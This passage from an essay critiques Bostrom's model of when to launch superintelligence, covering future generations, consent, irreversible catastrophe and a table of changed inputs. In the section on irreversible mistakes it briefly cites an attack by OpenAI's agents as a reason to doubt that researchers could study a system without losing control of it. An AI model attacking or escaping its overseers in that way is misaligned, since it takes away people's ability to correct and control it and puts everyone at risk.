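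Bostrom's argument is reasonable if superintelligence would restore people's youth. But giving priority to the worst-off doesn't settle how much risk they would choose to take. A poor parent with little to lose personally may still refuse to risk a child's life.

### Future generations

Many critics object that Bostrom left out everyone who has not been born. One wrote in the forum discussion of the paper that this choice determines the answer before any calculation. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. If a medieval alchemist had offered a potion with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, the simple calculation would have favored drinking it, because 5 percent of 1,400 years is 70 years, more than most people then had left.

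Bostrom replied that he does not consider this the correct moral view, though it might form part of a more complicated one. His earlier papers had worked out what follows if future people count fully, and he thought it equally legitimate to examine what follows if only people alive now count. He added that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live.

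That is a fair description of most government spending, but people can care more about the living and still care whether humanity continues. One forum reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their expected lifespan for later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. This modest concern for the future would cut the risk at launch by about two-thirds, from 19 percent to 6.

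Even when future generations count, it can be rational to launch superintelligence before the risk reaches zero, because other disasters could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching against these threats. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. He was also worried to find that people who care only about their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

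People may also want their own children to outlive them. Bostrom accepts this but thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents might delay a launch for their grandchildren while the young might hurry it for their grandparents. Häggström objects that this discussion, too, covers only people who are already alive. He suspects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and one of Bostrom's defenders on the forum pointed to research in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

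### A gamble that nobody can refuse

Häggström faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent. A heart patient can turn down surgery, but if one company launches superintelligence, everyone takes the risk, including people who would have refused. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a developer should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

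A forum critic similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the people who end up deciding probably won't be those with the best claim to do so. This is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a developer to act on it.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. By that measure, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call killing 97 percent of people monstrous, and the gamble is even worse if humanity's survival counts for anything, because it will probably leave nobody alive.

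Bostrom replied that saying his model makes a 97 percent risk acceptable would be highly misleading, since it shows only that life expectancy would rise. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. But someone who launches a system that might kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress. In the harbor example used earlier for drug regulation, this person would be a captain who forces the whole town onto an unchecked boat because some residents need a doctor across the bay. The claim that a death from delay counts as much as a death from early release is much weaker for AI than for medicines.

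### A mistake that nobody could correct

Early release worked well for MRAPs and Waymo's cars because people could find and fix faults. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to fix the fault, so testing after full deployment would save no one.

This makes waiting more valuable than a comparison of two fixed dates suggests. Developers can still launch after waiting a year, but they can't undo the launch of a fatal system. Bostrom's pause before deployment partly addresses this problem, provided that researchers can study the system without losing control of it. The attack by OpenAI's agents is a reason to doubt that they can.

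Waiting also causes irreversible losses, because people die in the meantime. If a temporary pause became a permanent ban, later generations would lose the benefits too. Some forum critics also pointed out that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since a superintelligence could leave people alive in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model does not include lives worse than death.

### Inputs that reverse the recommendation

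Bostrom's basic model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant annual death rate of 2.5 percent, which gives the right average lifespan but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the actual number. The real rate is about 0.76 percent, because most people are young enough to survive a delay of several years.

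The next table starts with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's best wait in that case is eight months. Each row then changes one assumption, except the row that combines discounting with a better life. The death rate of 1 percent allows for today's population growing older.

| Change | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 19% |
| Safety research lowers the risk by only 5% a year | None | 20% |
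| 3% discount, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 20% |
| 3% discount alone | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Superintelligence has a 10% chance of curing aging | 2.8 years | 15% |
| 1% of people die each year during the wait | 8.6 years | 8% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 10.8 years | 6% |
| People give up 10% of their expected lifespan for later generations | 10.9 years | 6% |

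Correcting the death rate lengthens the wait more than discounting does. The correction doesn't depend on a disputed moral view or on doubt about the cure, but it changes the result from launching within months to waiting more than eight years.

Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the cure as soon as superintelligence arrives, although trials, manufacturing and prices have slowed the spread of earlier treatments. If superintelligence mostly prevented disease and people still grew old, the gain in life expectancy might be closer to 20 years than to his 1,360.

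People might also find a way to slow aging without superintelligence, which Bostrom acknowledges would lengthen the best pause. In his first scenario, with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as developers had a capable system. With a lower discount rate, it would be almost 15 years. Critics complained that he never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is. He answered that progress on aging has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

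If nearly capable AI helped terrorists make biological weapons or set off a war, waiting would become more dangerous, which would favor moving sooner. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 20 percent, doubling the death rate during the pause cuts the best wait from 1.3 years to under seven months.

### How the result spreads

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that he has left the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He fears that people will use the paper to justify rushing ahead, and that Bostrom can then disown the conclusion by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for first publishing the half of the analysis that leaves out future generations.

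The paper's bold claims spread more easily than its limits. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* told readers that superintelligence raises expected lifespan even with "up to 97% chance of extinction". This accurately describes the simple model, but a reader could easily mistake it for advice. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted the paper's abstract, which states the main limit only in the phrase "person-affecting stance". Few people outside philosophy would know that this excludes everyone not yet born.

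Bostrom's own wording also varies between versions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the same sentence of the version he posted on the forum, he writes only that this "becomes plausible".
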